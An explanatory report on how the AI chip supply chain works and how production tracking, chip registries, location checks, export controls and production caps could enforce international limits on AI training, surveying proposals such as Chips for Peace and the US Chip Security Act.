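# Controlling the AI chip supply chain to enforce international agreements on AI

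## How AI chips are made and why controlling them could limit AI development

AI chips are processors built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. Companies buy them mainly for data centres, where thousands of chips work together on one task. Examples include the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American firm Nvidia, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Only a few firms in a few countries can carry out the hardest steps of making them, so governments and researchers have come to see the chip supply as a way to enforce rules on AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. More ambitious proposals would use chip production to enforce an international agreement among states to limit how large an AI system anyone may train.

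### From design to data centre

To create an AI chip, designers at a firm such as Nvidia first decide what it should do. They then write an abstract model of its circuits and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn that model into a physical layout of billions of transistors. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, firms like Nvidia employ tens of thousands of people, and a cutting-edge design takes a year or longer. Designers also have to choose a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, early in the process. Each fab issues a kit of technical rules for its own production process, and the layout has to follow them, so a designer who loses access to one fab cannot simply send the same files to another.

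The fab starts from wafers, discs of extremely pure silicon usually 300 mm across, which suppliers grow in furnaces, slice and polish. It also needs photomasks, which act as custom stencils for the circuit pattern. In lithography, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and transfers the mask's pattern onto it with ultraviolet light. Etching then removes material from the gaps in the pattern. Other machines add substances that change the silicon's electrical properties, polish the surface and lay down metal wiring, and the cycle repeats for each layer. A contaminant at any point can ruin a chip, so the fab's profit depends on its yield, the percentage of chips without defects. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts production at four to six months and more than 500 stages.

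Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and almost everything absorbs it, including air, according to *What EUV lithography is* by the German laser maker TRUMPF. The machine therefore works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. To produce the light, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse vaporises it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The generator repeats this 50,000 times a second. The technology took more than two decades to develop, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the company's spending on the research at over €6 billion in 17 years.

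A newcomer would need more than the machines to compete. A leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) stresses the know-how engineers need to tune the process until enough chips work for the fab to be profitable. Much of that knowledge comes from running a fab, so it is hard to copy.

A finished wafer yields dozens of AI processors, but each would spend most of its time waiting for data without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers stack several memory chips, run vertical connections through the silicon, and supply the stack for mounting right beside the processor. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the earlier H200. Memory has become the most expensive component. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that memory made up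 about two-thirds of component costs by the end of 2025.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. Testing the wafer and cutting it up takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing then take about eight more. The leading method, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls CoWoS, places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Packaging cannot begin until the memory is available, and Epoch AI notes that a failed attempt can ruin both the processor and the memory.

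A shortage of any one of these inputs can limit the output of finished AI chips. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the bottleneck. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the bottleneck. Processor wafers were easier to get throughout this period because AI firms could outbid phone and PC makers for them. This matters for an agreement because a government that controls memory or packaging can restrict the output of finished AI chips without controlling the fab that makes the processor.

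Contractors then mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks, in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* describes this part of the chain as much harder to trace because it involves so many components. A working cluster also needs switches, network adapters and optical connections (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). The racks then go into a data centre that can power and cool them. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. Few companies handle the chips up to packaging and many do afterwards, so AI chips are easiest to count before they reach the server builders.

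### How much computing an AI system takes

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of a chip's speed. For example, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gave the European Union's legal limit in operations per second, but the law sets it as a total number of operations.

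Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it is a rough guide to a cluster's actual performance.

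A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a law or agreement forbids, licenses or monitors an activity. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. Developers had already passed 10^24 FLOP when the proposal appeared. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about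 4 × 10^24.

An H100 chip can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves half of that, each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second.

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | about 1 | 7 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 120 | 2 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 1,200 | 20 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 12,000 | 200 years |

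Developers who use 16-bit arithmetic would need roughly twice as many chips. For the largest models, they can't make up for a small cluster by running it longer, because the chips would go out of date before training finished. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Developers therefore use very large clusters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an estimated 10,000 chips and GPT-4, reportedly, on 25,000 of a faster type. By 2025, the largest systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had more than 100,000.

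The table also shows that training the largest models takes thousands of chips, while a run at the 10^24 limit needs only a hundred or so. Enforcing an agreement by controlling the chip supply is therefore much easier if the threshold is high. Scher and colleagues set a low threshold, so they propose prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

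Later proposals for governing AI through its hardware mostly build on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They credit Tim Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. They argue that anyone who can limit computing power, or "compute", can limit the most capable AI. More compute reliably produced better models, so developers kept paying for more, and the amount used for notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Sastry and colleagues then name four properties of compute that make such limits practical.

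Compute is detectable because large clusters need big buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. And it is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent.

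The last property is that the industry is concentrated. The whole supply-chain approach depends on this, and it is still true. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each layer of the AI economy on the index that competition authorities use, where 10,000 means a single supplier. EUV lithography scored 10,000 and advanced packaging 8,100, compared with about 1,150 for the use of frontier models.

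Data and algorithms can stay secret for a while, but once someone publishes them, copying them costs almost nothing and nobody can recall them. The same is true of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, if a thief or an insider gets them out. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one place at a time, and while one user occupies it, others can't use it. Sastry and colleagues rated the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, as follows.

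| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the case for controlling chips rests partly on the other ingredients being harder to control. Governments' chance of controlling hardware may still not be good. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, that better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations, and that some dangerous specialised models may never need much compute. They also note that finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is running there.

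### Denial and accounting

Debates about chip controls often confuse two uses of control over supply. It can keep chips from states outside an agreement. It can also let the parties to the agreement keep track of every chip and check how it is used.

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, an early and clear statement of the denial strategy, Khan (2021) argued that the United States and its allies should refuse China the equipment, materials and software for advanced fabs so that it continues to depend on imported chips. They could then sell it chips for peaceful commerce and withhold them for weapons or surveillance. Such a policy requires agreement only among the suppliers, but it does not let anyone see inside the buyer's data centres.

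Bernabei and colleagues describe a body, modelled on the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would track chips around the world and check whether developers use them as they say. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" for a single data centre. The operator records what its chips have done, outside verifiers test the record, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

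Suppose two rival states, each with a million H100-equivalents, agree not to train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Even if every supplier refuses to sell chips to anyone outside the agreement, either state can still cheat. If one declares its million chips and hides another 20,000, the hidden chips can complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 14 hours. The other state knows this, so it has a reason to cheat first. Factory production records would help. If they show that 1,020,000 chips went to a state that declared a million, its rival can demand to see the other 20,000.

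Verifiers also need to check the declared chips, where even a small share of unexplained activity could hide a forbidden training run. A million H100-equivalents provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, and a 10^24 FLOP run uses about 280,000 of them, or 0.003%. If verifiers could account for 99.9% of chip-hours, the rest would still be enough for about thirty forbidden runs a year. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the rest would not be enough for even one. This calculation somewhat overstates the difficulty, since scattered chip-hours are useful only if the chips can work together over a distance, but Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make that easier. The small margin for error explains why Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips, at least initially.

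Denying chips to outsiders, then, is one part of a larger scheme. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into steering all new chips into monitored facilities, finding the chips that already exist, and preventing misuse inside the facilities. Refusing to ship chips to outsiders helps with the first task but contributes little to the other two. An embargo would not remove chips that have already been delivered. Chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

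Denying rivals access to chips might be enough in one situation. Scher and Thiergart allow that if strong export controls preserved the American lead and strong security prevented the theft of model weights, the United States could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a time. But this would be an alternative to an agreement between rivals, and it would last only while the rivals stayed behind.

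Export controls can make inspection easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to accept it. But a state that expects to be denied chips has a strong reason to build its own fabs, a danger that Sastry and colleagues list under "decoupling". The other parties could not count chips at those fabs, which would make inspection harder.

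## How chips would be tracked and withheld under an agreement

An agreement that limits AI through hardware fails if anyone can secretly gather enough chips to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten set out three tasks for preventing this: bringing new chips into a control regime of monitored facilities, finding the chips outside it, and preventing misuse within it. Success at the first makes the second much easier. If no new chips leak out, the hidden stock can't grow after a state joins, so the parties need to search for hidden chips only at that point.

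The parties first have to agree which chips the agreement covers. Koopmanschap and Barten include only AI chips for data centres and leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. American export law already sets performance thresholds for restricted chips. An agreement could also use thresholds, though the parties would have to update them as designers released chips that fell just below.

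### Counting chips at the factory

Tracking would start at the fabs that make the processors, the plants that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging plants that join the two. Inspectors at a fab would record how many wafers go in and how many working processors come out. At a memory plant, they would count the HBM stacks produced. At a packaging plant, they would count the processors and stacks that arrive and the finished chips that leave. The small number of plants makes this practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fewer than two dozen fabs could make chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM.

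Inspectors would want all three sets of records because a cheat would have to make them agree. Suppose a fab makes a processor with a die (the bare piece of silicon cut from the wafer) of 814 mm², the size of the H100's. A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 86.8 such dies. But rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle, so the standard estimate subtracts the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die of the same area:

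π × 150² / 814 − π × 300 / √(2 × 814) ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63 dies

If 80% of the dies work, each wafer yields about 50 good chips, and 1,000 wafers yield about 50,000. At five memory stacks per chip, the packaging plant needs 250,000 stacks. If the memory makers report supplying 260,000, the extra 10,000 are enough for 2,000 more chips, so up to that many chips are unaccounted for. The yield and the reported figures are illustrative, and real ones would vary by product and month.

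Running at half their peak rate, 2,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about six days, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take them about 19 months. Failing to account for 2,000 chips could therefore be alarming under an agreement that limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP but tolerable under one that limits them to 10^26 FLOP.

The gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Memory makers scrap stacks that fail late tests, hold inventory for later orders and send samples to customers. They may also ship stacks in one reporting period that arrive in the next. Ten thousand stacks are about 4% of the reported total, so a modest stockpile could explain all of them. Failed assembly is a less convincing explanation, because if it ruins the processor along with its memory, it uses up both in the normal ratio and leaves no surplus stacks.

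Inspectors would therefore ask to see the scrap and the warehouse. They would also look for 2,000 extra processors, since the memory is useless for AI without them. On 1,000 wafers, each percentage point of yield is worth about 630 processors, so a fab could hide 2,000 by understating its yield by a little over three points. Yields also change as engineers tune the process, so the fab's own summary figure is weak evidence. Test results for each wafer would be better evidence, as would a count of the thin slices of wiring silicon that the packaging plant uses, since each finished chip needs one.

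Even honest records would leave some doubt, because a 1% error on the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 would be 200,000 chips. Nuclear inspectors also work with imperfect records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines these records with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery.

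Inspecting a fab requires no fundamentally new technology, but manufacturers may resist it. Their advantage rests on know-how that competitors want, and an international inspectorate would probably include people from those competitors' countries. Inspectors could stay at the gates and count wafers, chips and scrap, which would expose less of the process but make the reported yield harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten's favourable assessment of production tracking covers only technical feasibility, not these commercial and legal obstacles.

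### From the packaging plant to the data centre

Once a chip leaves the packaging plant, verifiers need to know that the chip they see later is the same one. A printed serial number is easy to copy or move. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is harder to fake. The verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the verifier checks the signature. Nvidia already fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture for its own security functions. Researchers have also suggested using tiny random differences between chips as fingerprints, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the security and feasibility of this method still need work.

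A chip registry would record each chip's identity, owner and location from factory to destruction. The packaging plant would create the entry. Each later holder, such as a shipper, server builder or data-centre operator, would confirm receipt, and the previous holder would remain responsible for the chip until then. These confirmed handovers form the chain of custody. When a chip reached a monitored facility, inspectors would check it against its entry. The registry would also have to cover the end of a chip's life, because an operator could otherwise report working chips as broken and sell them.

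*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes recording chips' serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries no single participant can secretly change. The ledger would not reveal whether a chip's location was false when it was entered, so inspectors would still have to physically check the chips.

The supply chain is probably weakest where chips pass through the many server builders. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that theft in transit becomes more attractive as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Governments could look for diversion in customs data, for example by comparing a country's chip imports with its later exports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of trade analysis as usable today and a registry as achievable in the near term.

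Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips at data centres and install security cameras there, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. The parties could do this immediately, without new hardware, but every host government would have to let foreign inspectors in.

### Location checks after sale

A chip can also help prove where it is. In the leading method, a trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 km away. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 30 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the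 answer, but cannot make it seem nearer than it is.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. The method can work through software on existing chips with suitable security functions, including the H100, but it depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracts the key can respond from another machine at the approved site while the chip runs elsewhere. A chip that stays offline can't respond, so an agreement would need to treat a prolonged lack of response as a reason to inspect.

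Alphabet reportedly already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across sites and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Because customers run the tool themselves, it is of limited use against those who smuggle chips.

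The American chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether compulsory checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm the account, but independent experts had told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The evidence supports the feasibility of rough location checks on ordinary customers, but there is much less evidence on whether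 the checks would withstand a government with its own chip laboratory.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would turn some of these ideas into law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip bills in early December. By 9 December the Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

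The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps to verify whether someone has diverted them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists location trackers, on-site audits and legal attestations as possible mechanisms. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and any one could be enough. A written assurance from the exporter might therefore satisfy the law even where an agreement between rivals would require a physical count.

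Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require basic mechanisms, while the committee's version gives it a year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to impose them, if it chose to. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the text requires "periodic" audits but not surprise visits, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection seems right for an agreement, though the department could still write surprise visits into its rules.

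Congress has considered other wordings, so the deadlines in the enacted law may differ from the committee's. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga's June 2026 proposal for the defence bill, would start with an assessment of possible mechanisms on the day the law takes effect.

The committee's text allows the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. This provision receives little attention, but it may be the most useful one for an international agreement because it would begin a chip registry. However, the record is optional and covers only exports, and China would hardly accept a registry that left out most of the United States' chips.

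The Act is also national in scale and purpose. The Congressional Budget Office expects it to require ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. An inspectorate for the world's fabs and data centres would need far more. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's statement announcing its approval presents the bill as a way to defend America's advantage over China. A July 2025 draft in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives adds an incentive for other countries, since better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partners.

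Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

### Refusing transfers and limiting production

Tracking has little value if a registered owner can legally sell the chips to a state outside the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore propose a presumption of denial for transfers outside the regime. An export authority would refuse a transfer unless the applicant showed that it was safe. The rule would have to cover resale as well as the first sale, or a non-party could buy chips second-hand in a party's market. It could allow exceptions, for instance for a non-party that opened one data centre to inspectors.

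American export controls already work this way for some buyers. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence bill, would go further and block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. An agreement would need every party that makes, resells or hosts chips to apply the same presumption, because one lenient authority could let chips through to everyone else.

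Controls would also cover the machines that make chips, because a non-party with enough lithography, etching and testing equipment could eventually make chips that no inspector had counted. Koopmanschap and Barten propose denying it this equipment and halting production at any fab that verifiers cannot track. Parties can order a halt at fabs on their own territory, but they can only cut off a non-party's fab from machines, parts and servicing. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of its size and complexity. They expect that to change if much less capable chips become enough to violate an agreement, and they suggest registering chipmaking machines as well as chips.

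Production caps would limit how many chips the parties make. The parties might, for example, match each year's output to the number of chips that monitored data centres could install that year, so that none sat in warehouses. They could enforce the cap by limiting the supply of HBM, since five million stacks are enough for at most one million chips with five stacks each. A cap on the number of chips would allow more computing power with every faster generation, so it would be better to set the cap in H100-equivalents. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production controls modelled on the manufacturing rules for medicines, under which a regulator supervises the process in the factory as well as the finished product.

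As a last resort, the parties could stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically feasible because so few plants would have to stop, and verifiers could use satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab had shut down. A complete shutdown would also disrupt the supply of phones and computers, whose processors come from some of the same fabs. Stopping AI packaging or HBM production would harm other industries less, but inspectors would have to stay inside working plants to check that nobody had restarted it.

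### Hidden chips and misuse

To find chips outside the regime, inspectors can first work out how many are missing by subtracting the declared and destroyed chips from the total ever made. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites and small sites are hard to recognise. Satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers can then help locate the missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder for sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

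The third task is to prevent misuse inside monitored facilities. Verifiers could measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart are particularly interested in limiting connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, since text takes up little space, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates used in training with other groups. If verifiers still doubted that a facility was complying, they could cut its power.

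Several proposals would build controls into the chip itself. One control would count the chip's operations, and another would shut the chip down unless it regularly received a new licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had them. Factory inspectors would also matter, because verifiers would need to know that the plant had built in the agreed circuits and not a modified version.

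A determined government would probably find a way to defeat these circuits. It could take a few chips apart in a laboratory, and commercial security hardware has a poor record. Researchers have repeatedly broken into SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs, for example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for tamper evidence, a more modest standard than resisting every attack. A tamper-evident device only has to show reliably that somebody attacked it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers.

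Tamper-evident seals can be enough inside a monitored facility, even if the chip's own defences are weak, because a broken seal warns the other parties. They can then demand an explanation, inspect the rest of the site or suspend deliveries, and a potential cheat has to weigh a forbidden training run against that response. But the warning has to come before the run is finished. If inspectors checked seals once a month, about 390 chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP run between visits, while a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 39,000. Monthly checks might therefore suffice if the agreement set a high compute threshold, but a low one would call for cameras or permanent inspectors.

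Tamper evidence does not help with smuggled chips. Nobody will inspect the seal on a chip in a hidden data centre, and the chip's owner has no reason to keep the seal intact. For these chips, the parties would need controls that stop the chips from working, such as an off-switch that takes effect when a licence expires. These controls need the most development. They also raise a political problem, because whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's data centres. One design would require approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out the arrangements in detail.

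### Which measures exist, and who proposes them

Most of the low-technology measures are available now, but governments use them only for national export policy, if at all. Measures that would reduce the need for foreign inspectors are less developed.

| Measure | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips and EUV machines | In force under national laws |
| Customs-data analysis | Usable now |
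| Companies' tracking of their own chips | Reportedly in use at Alphabet; Nvidia offers customers a monitoring tool |
| Inspections of fabs and data centres | Technically ready for data centres, some preparation needed for fabs; no AI agreement provides for either |
| Location checks by response time | Between prototype and product; no legal requirement yet |
| International chip registry | Proposed; needs engineering but no fundamental research |
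| On-chip metering and off-switches | Proposed designs; need research and development |
| Treaty-based production caps or a halt | Proposed only |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals in enough detail to show which supply measures each contains. Besides Al Ramiah and colleagues, the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues and the survey by Scher and Thiergart, they cover *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and three studies of verification: *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025).

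| Supply measure | Proposals that contain it |
|---|---|
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | Al Ramiah and colleagues; Scher and colleagues |
| Production caps | Al Ramiah and colleagues; Scher and colleagues |
| Export controls on AI chips | Al Ramiah and colleagues; Scher and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
| Export controls on other chips | Scher and colleagues |
| Limits on non-parties' cloud access | Scher and colleagues |
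| Fab inspections | Wasil and colleagues; Harack and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
| Detection of illegal chip trade | Scher and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues |
| Production tracking | All except Miotti and colleagues and Wasil and colleagues |
| Registry of chip locations | All except Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Financial intelligence | Wasil and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
| Reporting of computing use | Scher and colleagues; Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre; Baker and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |

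The classification involves some judgement. For example, Al Ramiah and colleagues have no entry for a location registry, although they propose a global supply registry with blockchain serial numbers.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals cover misuse of monitored chips more than supply or hidden chips. In their tables, the eight proposals have 56 entries for measures against misuse, 34 for supply measures and 30 for detecting hidden chips. Part of the difference arises because the tables list 15 kinds of measure against misuse and only 11 for supply. But supply still comes last after adjusting for this, since the average supply measure appears in about 39% of the proposals, compared with 47% for the other two tasks.

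On the supply side, the proposals focus mostly on counting chips. Seven have a location registry and six track production, but only two would cap production or control chipmaking equipment. Those two also set the lowest training limits among the four proposals that specify one: 10^24 FLOP for Scher and colleagues and 10^25 FLOP for Al Ramiah and colleagues. The other two, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, would forbid training only above 10^27 FLOP, and neither would cap chip production or control chipmaking equipment.

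## The view that the United States and its allies should control supply and admit others on conditions

Several researchers would give the job of keeping the registry, sending inspectors and refusing shipments to the countries that already make AI chips and the machines used to produce them. These countries would agree on safety rules among themselves and sell chips to other states that accepted them. States that refused, or that broke the rules later, would lose their supply.

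### The case for starting with the suppliers

A suppliers' club could start quickly because it needs the consent of only a few governments, most of which already coordinate their export controls with the United States. An agreement that needed China's signature might take many years. Other countries could also come to accept the club's rules without a global negotiation, since those that want to train large models have few other places to buy chips.

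*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) sorts American thinking on AI exports into three strategies. Under "control", the United States would keep its best technology within a small group of close allies. Under "diffusion", American companies would sell as widely as possible before Chinese competitors took the market. Under "leverage", the United States would trade chips for concessions. Proposals for a club that admits other countries on conditions mostly follow the leverage strategy. A buyer might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft, check who rents its computing power and keep a chip registry. But suppliers can set such conditions only if they can refuse a sale, so leverage requires many of the same export controls as denying chips outright.

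Supporters also think a clear lead would make AI development safer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies in a close race with China would feel more pressure to cut corners on safety, and that authoritarian governments tend to suppress bad news, as the Soviet Union did before the Chernobyl disaster. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues that gives the first argument some support, because closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous in it. In the same model, however, spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Even with a lead, the club would need rules to make sure its members used the extra time for safety.

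### Chips for Peace

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI and a former OpenAI employee. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would make three commitments.

The first is to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, at home. Members would agree on standards aimed only at preventing global catastrophes, such as those caused by an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities before release. The agreement would not cover models that lack these capabilities, so each country could treat them as it liked. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies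 that provide the largest amounts of computing power.

The second commitment is that the countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits with those that would otherwise gain little, especially in the Global South. They could offer subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help design these programmes from the start, partly because many of them feel that similar nuclear programmes fell short of their promises.

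Under the third commitment, non-proliferation, members would try to stop outsiders from building or acquiring high-risk systems. They would protect model weights from theft and coordinate export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. They might extend these controls to large amounts of rented computing power and to the weights of dangerous models.

Each commitment is meant to make the others easier to accept. Benefit-sharing compensates states for the cost of regulation, and export controls keep outsiders from undercutting members with looser rules. A central organisation would publish the standards, but national governments would put them into law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would review one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that combats money laundering. A state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose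 access to frontier hardware and software.

Giving members more hardware could weaken the threat of expulsion, though. O'Keefe warns that a state might accept chips and model weights, leave the agreement and keep both. Members could reduce this risk by offering benefits they can withdraw, such as access to models that run in another member's data centres. Recipients may find remote access less attractive, because a government can tax and regulate chips on its own soil and keep using them in a crisis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a country hosting even a few per cent of the world's AI computing power could gain leverage by threatening to take it offline.

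### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who worked on the 2024 study by Sastry and colleagues, sets out the steps in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to set safeguards and check whether states follow them, and a Secure Chips Agreement that would make chip exports depend on the agency's findings. The agreement copies Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts the nuclear material and equipment that can be exported to states that do not comply with international safeguards.

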